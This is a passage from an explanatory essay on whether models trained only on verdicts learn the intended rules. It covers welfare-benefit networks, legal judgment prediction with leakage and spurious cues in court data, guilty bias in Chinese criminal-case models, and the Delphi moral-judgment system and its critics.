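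The higher figure comes from the network's average output on the non-imputable cases, which was 0.875 when it should have been 0. An average output is not an error rate, and this one is inconsistent with the reported accuracy. The unlawfulness figures disagree in the opposite direction. An average output of 0.018 suggests almost no errors on lawful acts, while the accuracy implies that the network got about a fifth of them wrong. The accuracies are probably more reliable. They still support the researchers' conclusion that the three-layer network had learned imputability poorly, although their phrase "largely ignored" is too strong for the two-layer network.

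The likely reason is again the training data. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set with 250 cases without a duty would contain about four of those 16 on average, so the networks saw very few examples in which imputability decided the verdict.

### Testing and repairing a rationale

Steging and colleagues turned these experiments into a general test with three steps:

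1. Measure the system's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one part of the rationale.
3. Measure how the system performs on those sets, comparing its outputs with the expected ones as well as counting errors.

They compare the method to unit testing, in which programmers check each component of a program separately. The method works with any kind of model because it needs only the model's answers.

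Their later paper, *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), adds a fourth step, retraining the system on cases designed to correct the weaknesses the test exposed. The researchers generated cases from a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Each case had 32 yes-or-no facts, which determined five issues, and the verdict was a violation only if all five were satisfied. The score was a correlation between the network's verdicts and the correct ones, from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect agreement.

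A network trained on 5,000 ordinary cases scored 99.5 overall, but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complex issues. The researchers then replaced the training set with one of the same size in which every case without a violation failed on exactly one issue. Scores on the two complex issues rose to 98.3 and 99.1, and the overall score also rose slightly. These tailored cases helped most when the training set was small. They still helped when the researchers flipped facts at random, until roughly 30% of the facts were wrong.

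These weaknesses were milder than those in the welfare experiment, and the repair worked for the same reason. The repair requires someone to know the conditions in advance, which limits its use with an old body of case law whose principles are in dispute. A developer teaching an assistant the company's own policy is better placed, and can write more refusals like the one involving the architect who wants his address kept private, where only consent is missing.

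### Language models that state the hidden rule

The networks in these experiments were not pretrained, so age was just one of 64 columns of numbers, with nothing to indicate what it meant. By contrast, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) found that a pretrained language model can sometimes find a hidden rule and state it.

In five tasks, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now outdated, on examples that each revealed a little about a hidden fact. They then asked the models about the fact itself, with no examples in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. The fine-tuning data contained no such questions.

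| What the training examples contained | What was hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and directions between a numbered city and known cities at least 2,000 km away | Which city it was, such as Paris | GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time |
| Single flips of a named coin | Whether it landed heads 70% or 80% of the time | The models' probabilities revealed the right bias for 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models, but absolute accuracy was not high |
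| Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | The definition of each, such as *x* + 14 | GPT-3.5 could write the definitions of most simple functions but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition |
| Inputs and outputs from an unnamed mixture of two functions | Which two functions they were | The models predicted outputs almost perfectly but did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than the baseline |
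| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each variable | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |

Some answers went well beyond the form of the training examples. A model trained to calculate a function's output from its input could also work out the input from the output. The models could learn functions with large constants, such as *x* + 883, so they were probably not just recalling common examples from pretraining. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them.

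On the mixture task, the models performed nearly perfectly on the training distribution but could rarely identify the functions that had produced it. They also had difficulty combining functions, beating the baselines by 6% on composing them and 20% on adding or subtracting them. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complex structures.

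The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a language model a rule that it can then state and use in new ways. But its training data contained no misleading cue. The thousands of distances were consistent with only one place on the map, and no feature of the examples offered an easier way to predict them. If rulings fit both consent and the word "lives", a model could predict them from the word alone.

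### Later experiments with language models

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested rules that the models could not have learned in pretraining. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as between two condos, by weighing five attributes. The weights were random, so a character might prefer small condos with low ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without revealing the weights. The weights implied by the models' decisions on new choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the true ones.

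The models could also report the weights they were using, though less accurately, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, their reports were almost unrelated to those weights. Weighing several attributes is closer to judging a case than arithmetic is. But as in the city task, the options differed only in attributes the rule used, so the models did not have to reject a false cue.

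Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 200 examples, each with two input numbers and an answer. Both adding 2 to the first number and subtracting 2 from the second always gave the correct answer. For example, inputs of 8 and 12 would have the answer 10. The test cases used inputs for which the two rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

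After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed the first number in 65.3% of test cases and the second in 34.7%, a split that nobody could have predicted from the training data. The researchers then added an instruction to use the second number to every training example, but when they tested the model without the instruction, it followed the second number in only 51.6% of cases. With a method that also trained the model to avoid the recorded answer after the wrong instruction, it followed the intended rule in between 96% and 100% of cases, whichever rule they intended.

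The same researchers ran a more realistic test with invented medical cases. Some training cases included an early suggestion about the diagnosis that was correct 70% of the time but added no clinical evidence. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly diagnosed 65.8% of new cases with no suggestion and 37.0% of those with a misleading one. Part of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning, since a model can learn to trust suggestions in pretraining. Their new method raised accuracy on the misleading cases to 45.2%, so most of the gap remained.

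Training on cases that isolate one condition can help language models as well. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to build a system that reads a policy and a situation and picks an action from a list. They trained it on matched pairs, such as two payment requests that differ only in whether the deadline has passed. On new pairs, it got both cases right 98.7% of the time, up from 30%. It also chose correctly in 73% of cases that combined an exception with a numerical threshold, a combination missing from its training.

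The improvement did not carry over to policies written by people. On 36 short decisions under such policies, the system was right half the time both before and after training. Its design may partly explain this, because it encoded the situation and each possible action separately to save time, and a version that processed them together got 86% right. Since the policy was always in the input, the experiment tested whether the system could apply a rule, not whether it could discover one. Rajput and colleagues also note that they had not yet changed the policy while keeping the facts the same, so the system may have learned the pattern of their templates instead of using the rule.

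*MatheMagic* (2025) tested whether training on many rules teaches a model to find new ones, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on invented rules of arithmetic. When the researchers trained the model on eight types of rule and tested it on another, it succeeded only if the new rule was exceptionally simple. They concluded that it had memorised superficial patterns. A model trained on one body of rulings does not need this general skill, but the result is a reason not to expect such training to produce it.

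### What small networks can show about language models

Bench-Capon's calculation also applies to language models, because it concerns the cases rather than the learner. A system of any size that ignores age and distance will score about 99% on his ordinary test, so language models need dedicated test sets too.

The small networks are a poor guide to which conditions a language model would miss, or how often. They received each fact in a separate column, whereas a language model has to extract the facts from text, and the wording may cause errors. But a modern language model might apply the pension ages of 60 and 65 correctly without having learned anything from the training cases, because these were the actual UK state pension ages in 1993.

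*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) turned generated arguments into puzzles about witness testimony and found that leading models of the time often failed even simple ones. The study prompted the models without fine-tuning them on decided cases, and its results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Researchers could make a direct comparison by rewriting the 2,400 welfare cases as short descriptions and fine-tuning a language model on each of three versions. The first would keep the original facts, the second would replace the names of those facts with meaningless labels, and the third would change the pension ages to, say, 40 and 52. If pretraining supplies the missing conditions, the model should do much better on the age test with the original facts than with the labels. The third version would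 show whether the model had learned the changed ages from the cases or was still using the ones from pretraining.

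## Models trained on real court decisions

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's verdict from a description of the case. Researchers use label-only training on published judgments, with the statement of facts as the input and the outcome as the label. They train a model on most of the cases and test it on the rest. Bench-Capon could write out the complete rule for his welfare benefit, but nobody can do that for real rulings, so a model's score is harder to interpret.

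Much of the data comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *The Judge Variable* (2025) recounts the early results. In 2016, Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy on 584 of the court's cases, half of which involved violations. Critics found lower accuracy when they applied similar methods to larger datasets. By 2019, neural networks trained on about 11,000 cases had reached 82%, but later work with 20,000 cases and newer models had more modest results.

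### Facts written after the decision

A published judgment is a poor substitute for the documents a judge reads before deciding. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft the facts section while the case is in progress but finalise it only after the court has decided. Staff can then choose and phrase the facts to support a known outcome. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) add in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* that researchers can rarely get claim forms or other pre-decision documents.

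*Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) describes three tasks that Medvedeva and colleagues distinguish. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment, which often takes only a keyword search. Outcome categorisation means sorting decided cases by verdict, usually after removing explicit mentions of it. Outcome forecasting means predicting a verdict from documents that existed before the decision. Much of the research has used categorisation as a practical substitute for forecasting.

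In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues trained models on documents that the European Court of Human Rights had produced before judgment. According to Watson and colleagues, these models did worse than models trained on text from the judgments. Leakage probably explains some of the gap, but the earlier documents may also omit facts that influenced the court.

A model trained on judgments can go wrong in at least three ways. Suppose it learns to predict the outcomes of unfair dismissal claims, and that each outcome depends on whether the employer gave the worker a fair hearing.

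| Failure | What the model does | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Predicts a win from the words "failed to follow its own procedure", which the judge wrote after deciding for the worker | Use documents from before the decision, or remove the words |
| Spurious correlation | Predicts a win because the employer is a restaurant, and restaurants lost most of the past cases | Change the type of business and see whether the prediction changes |
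| Insensitivity to a decisive fact | Still predicts a win after an edit gives the worker a fair hearing | Compare the two members of a matched pair |

Leakage and spurious correlation both involve surface cues, but a leaked cue appears only because somebody already knew the outcome. The type of business is a spurious cue that was on record from the start, so a model could use it even to forecast undecided cases. Insensitivity means that a model's predictions fail to reflect a relevant fact, such as the hearing. Removing every leaked phrase and hiding the type of business would not necessarily fix this.

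### Leaked phrases at the UK Employment Tribunal

Watson and colleagues studied leakage in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so they divided 13,253 judgments into 33,158 claims. For each claim, a model received a summary of the facts, averaging about 80 tokens, and a few words describing the claim. It then predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence.

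A language model had extracted the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome. Another, DeepSeek, labelled the 32,030 training claims. A human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims more carefully, by reading the full judgments.

The researchers scored the models by Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each kind of outcome. For wins, precision *P* is the share of predicted wins that really were wins, and recall *R* is the share of real wins that the model predicted. The F1 score combines the two:

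F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other results, here multiplied by 100. In the whole dataset, 48.8% of claims lost, 39.5% won and 11.7% had other results. A model that predicted a loss every time would be right for nearly half the claims, but its Macro-F1 would be about 22 because it would score zero on the other two outcomes.

The best model was a simple classifier. It gave each of 5,000 common three-word phrases a weight for each outcome, then added up the weights of the phrases in the text. Watson and colleagues used DeepSeek to flag 200 phrases that could give away the result, such as "respondents failed to" and "claimant failed to". They then trained and tested versions of the classifier with and without those phrases.

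| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Classifier with all the phrases | 62.3 |
| Classifier with only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| Classifier trained on all the phrases, with the 200 masked in the test | 60.9 |
| Classifier retrained after masking the 200 | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students who read the same summaries | About 51 |

Using only 4% of its phrases, the classifier did better than two doctoral students who specialised in employment law. Its success clearly did not require legal reasoning. Yet masking the same phrases before training lowered its score by less than a point. The flagged phrases were enough for a fairly high score but not necessary for one, because the rest of the text contained much of the same information.

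Watson and colleagues conclude that the retrained model used genuine legal signals, but their result supports only the weaker claim that other phrases also predicted the outcomes. Some of those phrases may describe relevant facts, and others may be leaks that DeepSeek missed. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked a sample of 30 phrases for leaks without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other 73% of the time. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate 67% of the time and with the professor only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

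The list probably includes some false alarms too. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", predicts a win. But unauthorised deduction from wages is an ordinary type of claim, and a worker could use those words when first making it. The phrase may predict a win only because it identifies the type of claim, and some types succeed more often than others. Depending on the purpose, that would be a spurious correlation or a useful base rate, but not leakage.

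The summaries provide more direct evidence of leakage. In about a quarter of the test claims (289), at least one of the two students found language that revealed the outcome. All but one of the standard classifiers scored higher on these claims than on the rest. The exception used single words, so it could not recognise a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed".

The labels limit what any model could learn about employment law from this record. Claims count as losses if the worker withdrew or settled them, or if the tribunal dismissed them for being late. A worker with an excellent case may settle, and the model then learns to associate the facts of that case with losing.

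The experiment is also weak evidence of how a fine-tuned language model would behave. A classifier that adds up the weights of phrases cannot work out whether an employer followed a fair procedure, even if its training data is clean. DeepSeek could attempt that, but the researchers only prompted it. It scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. A language model fine-tuned on the 32,030 claims might reason better about the facts, or it might pick up subtler leaks.

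### Distractors at the European Court of Human Rights

Santosh and colleagues used the dataset of about 11,000 human-rights cases from a 2019 study. One task was to predict from the facts whether the court had found any violation of the Convention. Their starting model, a neural network built on a language model pretrained on legal text, had a Macro-F1 of 81.2. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the score fell to 51.2, roughly what guessing would achieve.

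The paragraph numbers mattered because the court lays out admissible and inadmissible cases differently. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court rejected them without examining the complaint itself, for instance because the applicant had missed a deadline. The dataset labels these cases as non-violations. In an admissible case, a separate section on procedure comes before the facts, so the facts begin at a higher paragraph number. An inadmissible case has no such section, and its facts open with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer.

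That sentence contains the word "represented", which became another strong cue. Inserting the word into the facts of a case with a violation could flip a model's prediction to non-violation. Both cues are forms of leakage, since the layout depends on what the court has already decided. They also show why it is risky to combine different legal questions under one label. The dataset treats a late application the same as a complaint that fails on its merits, though the two have little in common.

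When Santosh and colleagues retrained the network without paragraph numbers, it scored 82.7, slightly higher than before. The tribunal classifier had also recovered when retrained without its flagged phrases. But masking those phrases only in the test data had lowered its score by just 1.4 points, whereas masking the paragraph numbers had lowered the network's score by 30. A model can rely heavily on a cue it does not need, so its score after retraining does not show how much it relied on the cue before.

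Other distractors were harder to delete. Some states face certain complaints more often than others, so the respondent state (the one accused) predicts the outcome. The length of the facts also predicts it, partly because the court needs fewer facts to reject an inadmissible case. The researchers looked for words with a similar effect by training small decision trees, which predict the outcome from a few words at a time, and repeatedly removing the words the trees had used. An expert on the court then marked those that had no legal relevance.

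They used adversarial training to make the network disregard the distractors. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the text into numbers, and another part predicts the verdict from them. The researchers added a third part that tries to recover a distractor, such as the respondent state, from the same numbers. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce

verdict loss − λ × distractor loss,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the distractor hard to recover, while the third part keeps trying to recover it. If this works, the encoder retains what it needs for the verdict and discards the state's identity.

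Santosh and colleagues then checked whether the network's predictions depended on the parts of the text that lawyers consider relevant. They estimated how much each paragraph contributed to a prediction and compared the highest-ranked paragraphs with those experts had marked. If the experts had marked ten paragraphs in a case, for example, the score was the share of the network's top ten that the experts had also marked. Each test used 50 cases.

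| Prediction task | Random choice | Original network | Paragraph numbers removed | All distractors countered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was any violation | 28.2% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Which Articles the state violated | 36.7% | 40.1% | 41.9% | 46.0% |
| Which of the alleged violations the court found | 36.7% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 44.9% |

The original network chose relevant paragraphs only slightly more often than chance. Countering the distractors helped in every task, but the gains were small, with margins of error of around three points. More than half of the paragraphs the network relied on were still ones the experts had not marked. The researchers suspect that it had shifted to other spurious cues that their method could not find. Its accuracy at predicting verdicts barely changed, so none of this would have been visible from accuracy alone.

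Some problems, such as prison overcrowding, recur in particular countries, so a state's record may help forecast verdicts. Someone who wants forecasts could reasonably keep the respondent state's identity in the data. But a court should not find a violation merely because of who the respondent is, so someone who wants to teach a model how to judge should remove it.

### Guilty bias in Chinese criminal cases

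Matched pairs test directly whether a model responds to a decisive fact. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs from real Chinese criminal cases, covering 261 charges. In each pair, the first version describes facts that establish the charge, and the second changes one condition so that the charge fails. For example, in the second version, a defendant who injured someone might have been stopping an attack in progress or too young to be criminally responsible.

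The researchers call this collection CAIL-MC. A language model removed any details in the original facts that revealed the outcome, then wrote the altered versions. Two graduate students in criminal law independently reviewed each of 12,564 candidate pairs, and a law professor settled the 1,492 disagreements. The reviewers rejected 1,086 pairs, often because the change did not excuse everything the defendant had done.

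The model was given the facts and a charge and had to say whether the facts established the charge. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found the charge established in both members of 624 of 1,147 development pairs, or 54%. Wang and colleagues use the term "guilty bias" for this tendency to convict despite a decisive fact. Training on the court record could not have caused the bias here, because the model had only been pretrained.

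Ordinary fine-tuning appeared to remove the bias. The researchers trained the model on 9,181 pairs, giving it the verdict for each member but no reasons. On new pairs, its Macro-F1 rose from 70.6 to 98.9. It decided both members correctly in 96.3% of the test pairs where it had previously found both guilty. GLM-4-9B, another small model, improved from 73.6 to 98.8.

The next test varied the amount of evidence. The researchers took 270 cases from two other Chinese datasets, LeCaRD and Criminal-S, and prepared four versions of each case: one with all the facts, one with fewer facts but still enough to establish the charge, one without support for at least one necessary condition, and one with only the accusation. They also rewrote the original test cases, giving some versions the full facts and others only a sentence saying that the defendant was accused of the crime.

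The table gives Qwen's results before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and after PROSE, the researchers' alternative method.

| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on matched pairs | 70.6 | 98.9 | 91.5 |
| Unsupported charges found established, LeCaRD | 85.0% | 94.3% | 45.7% |
| Unsupported charges found established, Criminal-S | 63.0% | 96.5% | 49.5% |
| Charge found established from the accusation alone | 93.8% | 100% | 10.3% |
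| Charge found established from the full facts of the same cases | 97.7% | 99.0% | 86.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was almost perfect on matched pairs but convicted every defendant when given only a bare accusation. On average, it was more confident about the bare accusations than about the full facts. The researchers tried raising the threshold for a guilty finding, but when it was high enough to cut convictions on bare accusations to 12.5%, the model convicted in only 18.7% of the cases with full facts.

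The fine-tuned model may have convicted almost everyone in the evidence tests because of how the researchers made the pairs. In the training data, a charge failed because the text included a fact that defeated it, such as self-defence or a psychiatric finding that the defendant could not control his actions, and never because evidence was missing. A model could therefore learn to convict unless it saw a fact of this kind. In the evidence tests, the researchers only deleted facts and never added any in the defendant's favour, so a model with this rule would convict almost everyone.

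This rule is partly correct, because self-defence does defeat many charges. The model may have learned that while learning nothing about the burden of proof. But the pairs also contained more superficial cues. The instructions for writing cases about mental incapacity required a forensic psychiatric evaluation, and the inserted facts may have had a recognisable style. Testing the model on misleading versions of these facts, such as an evaluation that found the defendant responsible or an attack that had ended before he struck back, would help show whether it relies on such cues. Wang and colleagues say that the results are consistent with a shortcut specific to how they constructed the pairs, but they did not run such a test.

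PROSE used the same training pairs to calculate a small change to the weights of one layer. The researchers first compared the model's internal activity on the two members of each pair that it already decided correctly. They used the differences to calculate how its activity should change on a case where it wrongly reached a guilty verdict. They then solved for the weight change that would produce this new activity while disturbing the model's correct decisions as little as possible.

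The resulting model responded much better to missing evidence, although it was less accurate on the pairs. It still convicted in nearly half of the cases with insufficient evidence, and it became worse at recognising charges that the evidence did support. In the Criminal-S cases, it wrongly rejected about 14% of these charges, up from about 3% before the change. Even so, the same training data led to very different rules, as in the optimizer experiment with handwritten digits.

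Wang and colleagues also show why a test needs both members of a pair. They made the original Qwen model uniformly less likely to convict, until it corrected as many wrongful convictions as PROSE. This change also reversed 17.5% of its correct guilty verdicts, while PROSE reversed 8.5%. The two would have scored equally on a test containing only innocent defendants.

### How well people predict verdicts from facts

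These failures may partly reflect the task, since the facts alone may not determine the verdict. Mumford and colleagues asked 41 final-year students to predict whether the court had found a violation in human-rights cases about the right to a fair trial. Eleven studied computer science and had no legal background, twenty were law students who had not studied the Convention, and ten were law students with some relevant experience. They made one prediction after reading the court's description of what had happened and another after reading the section on the relevant law.

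Overall, 51.1% of the students' answers were correct. Since 60% of the cases they saw were violations, always answering "violation" would have been right more often. The students with the most relevant experience were right 48.3% of the time, the other law students 53.2% and the computer scientists 49.1%. Reading the relevant law raised accuracy from 49.9% to 52.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

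The students spent about 11 minutes on each case and were not practising lawyers, so experts might do considerably better. They also saw only eight cases with verdicts, halfway through the study. A model trained on thousands of judgments can learn how often the court finds a violation in each kind of complaint, which would help it outperform the students whether or not it understood what makes a trial fair. The cases and scoring also differ from those in the machine-learning studies, so the students' 51% is not directly comparable with the networks' 82%.

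Mumford and colleagues conclude that the facts of a case are not enough, and suggest also giving models the earlier cases that the court relies on. They cite research suggesting that judges do not reach their verdicts from the facts alone. If so, training a model only on facts and verdicts leaves out some of what influenced the court, and surface cues may be the best predictors available to it.

### Whether precedents help through their facts or their arguments

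To compare Halsbury's and Goodhart's views of precedent, Valvoda and colleagues measured how much earlier cases add to predictions about new ones. Their data also came from the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments separate the facts from the arguments. They trained one network to predict, from the facts of the new case alone, which Articles of the Convention a state had violated. A second network also received the facts and outcomes of the precedents the court cited, as Goodhart's view suggests. A third received the precedents' arguments and outcomes, following Halsbury.

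The measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In this experiment, it is approximately

average loss without the precedents − average loss with them.

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. The result of a fair coin flip carries one bit of information, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The losses in earlier sections are also in nats.

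With only the new case's facts, the loss was 2.99 nats, summed over all the Articles. The precedents' facts reduced it to 2.81, a gain of 0.18 nats, and their arguments reduced it to 2.68, a gain of 0.31. The paper's abstract gives 0.38 nats for the arguments, but its results section gives 0.31, which matches the difference between the losses. By either figure the arguments were more informative, but they removed only about 10% of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 6% for the facts.

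The advantage varied between Articles. Arguments were more useful for predicting violations of the ban on torture and the right to a fair trial. Facts were more useful for the right to life, the ban on slavery, and the freedoms of thought and assembly. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges find it harder to develop a clear legal test for these rights, and so compare the facts more closely. Most individual Articles had too few cases to support firm conclusions.

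Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024), in *ECtHR-PCR*, found a similar pattern in a different task. Their systems used the facts of a new case to search for the earlier judgments that the court would cite in deciding it. One system's top 100 results included 32.2% of the cited cases when it searched the legal reasoning of earlier judgments, and 24.7% when it searched their facts. Two other systems also did better with the reasoning, by smaller margins. This supports Halsbury's view of which part of a precedent matters in practice, although the reasoning sections also discuss the important facts.

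These results are a reason to keep the arguments from past judgments in training data. Those arguments are available before a new case begins, so using them does not leak its verdict, but using the arguments in the new judgment would.

But the experiment did not compare label-only training with reasoned training. Each network received the precedents as part of its input and learned to predict the outcome, not to write reasons. The researchers also chose the precedents from the citations in the finished judgment, which nobody would have before the decision. And they cut the precedent text to at most 512 tokens, though the facts of a single case at this court average about 1,700 words.

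The arguments helped the network more than the facts did, but this does not show that the network understood them. At this court, the arguments name the Articles under discussion and the facts sections do not, so the arguments may have helped partly by identifying which rights were at issue. Goodhart's approach, which uses facts and verdicts, also gave the network some useful information. A measurement in nats cannot separate how much of that information concerned the principles behind the decisions from how much concerned the topics of the cases.

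## Models trained on moral verdicts and on refusal decisions

Courts usually publish some reasoning, even if researchers leave it out of the training data. People who call an everyday act rude or wrong often give no reason. Someone who trains a model on their verdicts has no official rationale to compare the model with. An AI company that trains a model to refuse certain requests usually has a policy, but the refusals may not mention it.

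### The Delphi experiment

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online. Anyone could type in an act and get a verdict, such as "it's good" for helping a friend or "it's bad" for helping a friend spread fake news. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent it more than four million queries.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with a version of T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, that had already been trained further on common-sense questions. They then fine-tuned it on the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments they assembled from existing datasets. Most of the annotators whose backgrounds are known were educated white Americans. Training took about 72 hours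 and four passes over the data.

The Norm Bank contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate human decisions, because the researchers created variants of the original judgments. For example, they used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to create a second statement, that doing so is rude, and paired it with an answer that disagrees. They also varied punctuation and grammar, and combined acts with different amounts of context. The answers are short, so this is close to label-only training, though answers such as "it's dangerous" or "it's irresponsible" hint at a reason.

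Crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers to 1,000 questions held back from training. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt. GPT-4 later scored 79.5% without examples. The comparison favoured Delphi because it had learned the annotators' habits and phrasing from similar data. All these models are now outdated.

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training examples (fewer than 2,000), and the rest added only about six percentage points. These figures don't show whether the model already had most of the relevant concepts from its earlier training or whether a few easily learned cues predict most everyday verdicts.

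The type of example also mattered, as it had in Bench-Capon's work on a welfare benefit. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of their model only on simple acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included compound acts, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixture was more accurate (89.7% against 87.1%), although its training set was only a seventh of the size.

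### Rewording and adding context

To test Delphi beyond the Norm Bank, the researchers wrote 259 situations that added context to simple acts. Delphi called mowing the lawn late at night rude, but okay for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. It accepted killing a bear to save a child but condemned killing one to please a child. A model that only added up pleasant and unpleasant words would struggle with the last case, since pleasing a child sounds nice.

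Delphi was 16.1% more accurate than GPT-3 on these situations. When extra context moved people's judgments in one direction, Delphi's always moved the same way, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the shift also matched. This is good evidence that Delphi responded to context, but the researchers had not designed the situations to set a particular cue against a particular principle.

Members of the public found weaknesses in Delphi by changing one detail at a time. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* varied the amount a parent spends on Christmas presents. Delphi rated $15 as reasonable, accepted $15,000 and $15 million, and objected only at $15 billion. Bench-Capon's networks had similarly granted his benefit to people of almost any age. Other answers depended on which near-synonym was used. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi rated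 becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Delphi's researchers also reported that it had trouble with unlawful acts that come with an excuse. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their example that being in a hurry should never justify running a red light.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for bias with 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", which combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people. They assumed that everyone has every right, so the correct answer was always to agree. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the wording was changed to "should have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2%. The researchers suggest that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. It may also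 have treated the first wording as a factual claim about whether poor people enjoy the right in practice.

For Delphi+, a later version, the researchers tried to fix these faults by selecting 78,131 queries from the public website, many about gender, race or other identities, and asking annotators to correct the answers. Adding these corrected answers to the training data cut disagreement with the rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

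The hybrid version added explicit rules to Delphi's verdicts. Given a description such as "mass genocide for greater good", it did the following:

1. It wrote paraphrases and split the description into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collected Delphi's verdicts on all of these, along with verdicts from rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral principles, such as "do not kill".
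3. It marked the verdicts that contradicted each other and searched for a large set that was consistent.
4. It took a majority vote among the verdicts that remained.

The hybrid system combines Delphi's judgments with rules from Gert's book, and people can trace each verdict to a rule or to one of those judgments. It was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Because the rules came from the book, the improvement on the public's queries is not evidence that Delphi had learned any such principles from the 1.7 million judgments it was trained on.

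### What an average of verdicts contains

Talat, Blix and colleagues made the best-known criticism of the project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that a model trained on a crowd's verdicts can at best reproduce a poll of that crowd at the time. The average of people's guesses at an ox's weight may be close to the truth because the ox has a weight, but Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have answers of this kind. A majority may be prejudiced, as many Europeans are against Roma people, and societies revise their morals through debate, which a model cannot take part in.

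They add that some of the verdicts aren't about morality. Delphi's verdict that it's bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy is medical advice, and its verdict that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee is a religious rule. A model trained on this mixture has to find one pattern that covers several kinds of "should".

When annotators follow different principles, a majority vote can produce a set of verdicts that fits none of those principles. Suppose one annotator condemns every lie, a second condemns whatever hurts someone, and a third condemns every broken promise. They judge three acts that break no promise: a hurtful lie, a kind lie and a hurtful truth. By majority vote, the hurtful lie is wrong and the other two are acceptable, but none of the three principles gives all three verdicts. A model could still learn the majority's rule, which is to condemn an act that has at least two of the three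 faults. This rule is consistent, but none of the annotators holds it or could defend it.

If a single annotator, chosen at random, judges each act, even that rule no longer fits the record. A third of the verdicts on hurtful lies will say "acceptable". The lowest average loss a model can reach on new cases of this kind is then

−(2/3) log (2/3) − (1/3) log (1/3) ≈ 0.64,

barely better than the 0.69 for guessing. To do better, the model would have to recognise which annotator was answering, perhaps from the style of the entry. And when a system like Delphi reports only its preferred verdict, a two-to-one split looks the same as near-unanimity.

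So averaging can leave patterns in the verdicts that are no longer connected to anyone's reasons. Talat and colleagues also object to presenting the system as purely descriptive, because they think a machine that answers "it's wrong" gives people moral guidance, whatever its makers intend. Contradictions that would be expected in a description of what people think are a defect in guidance.

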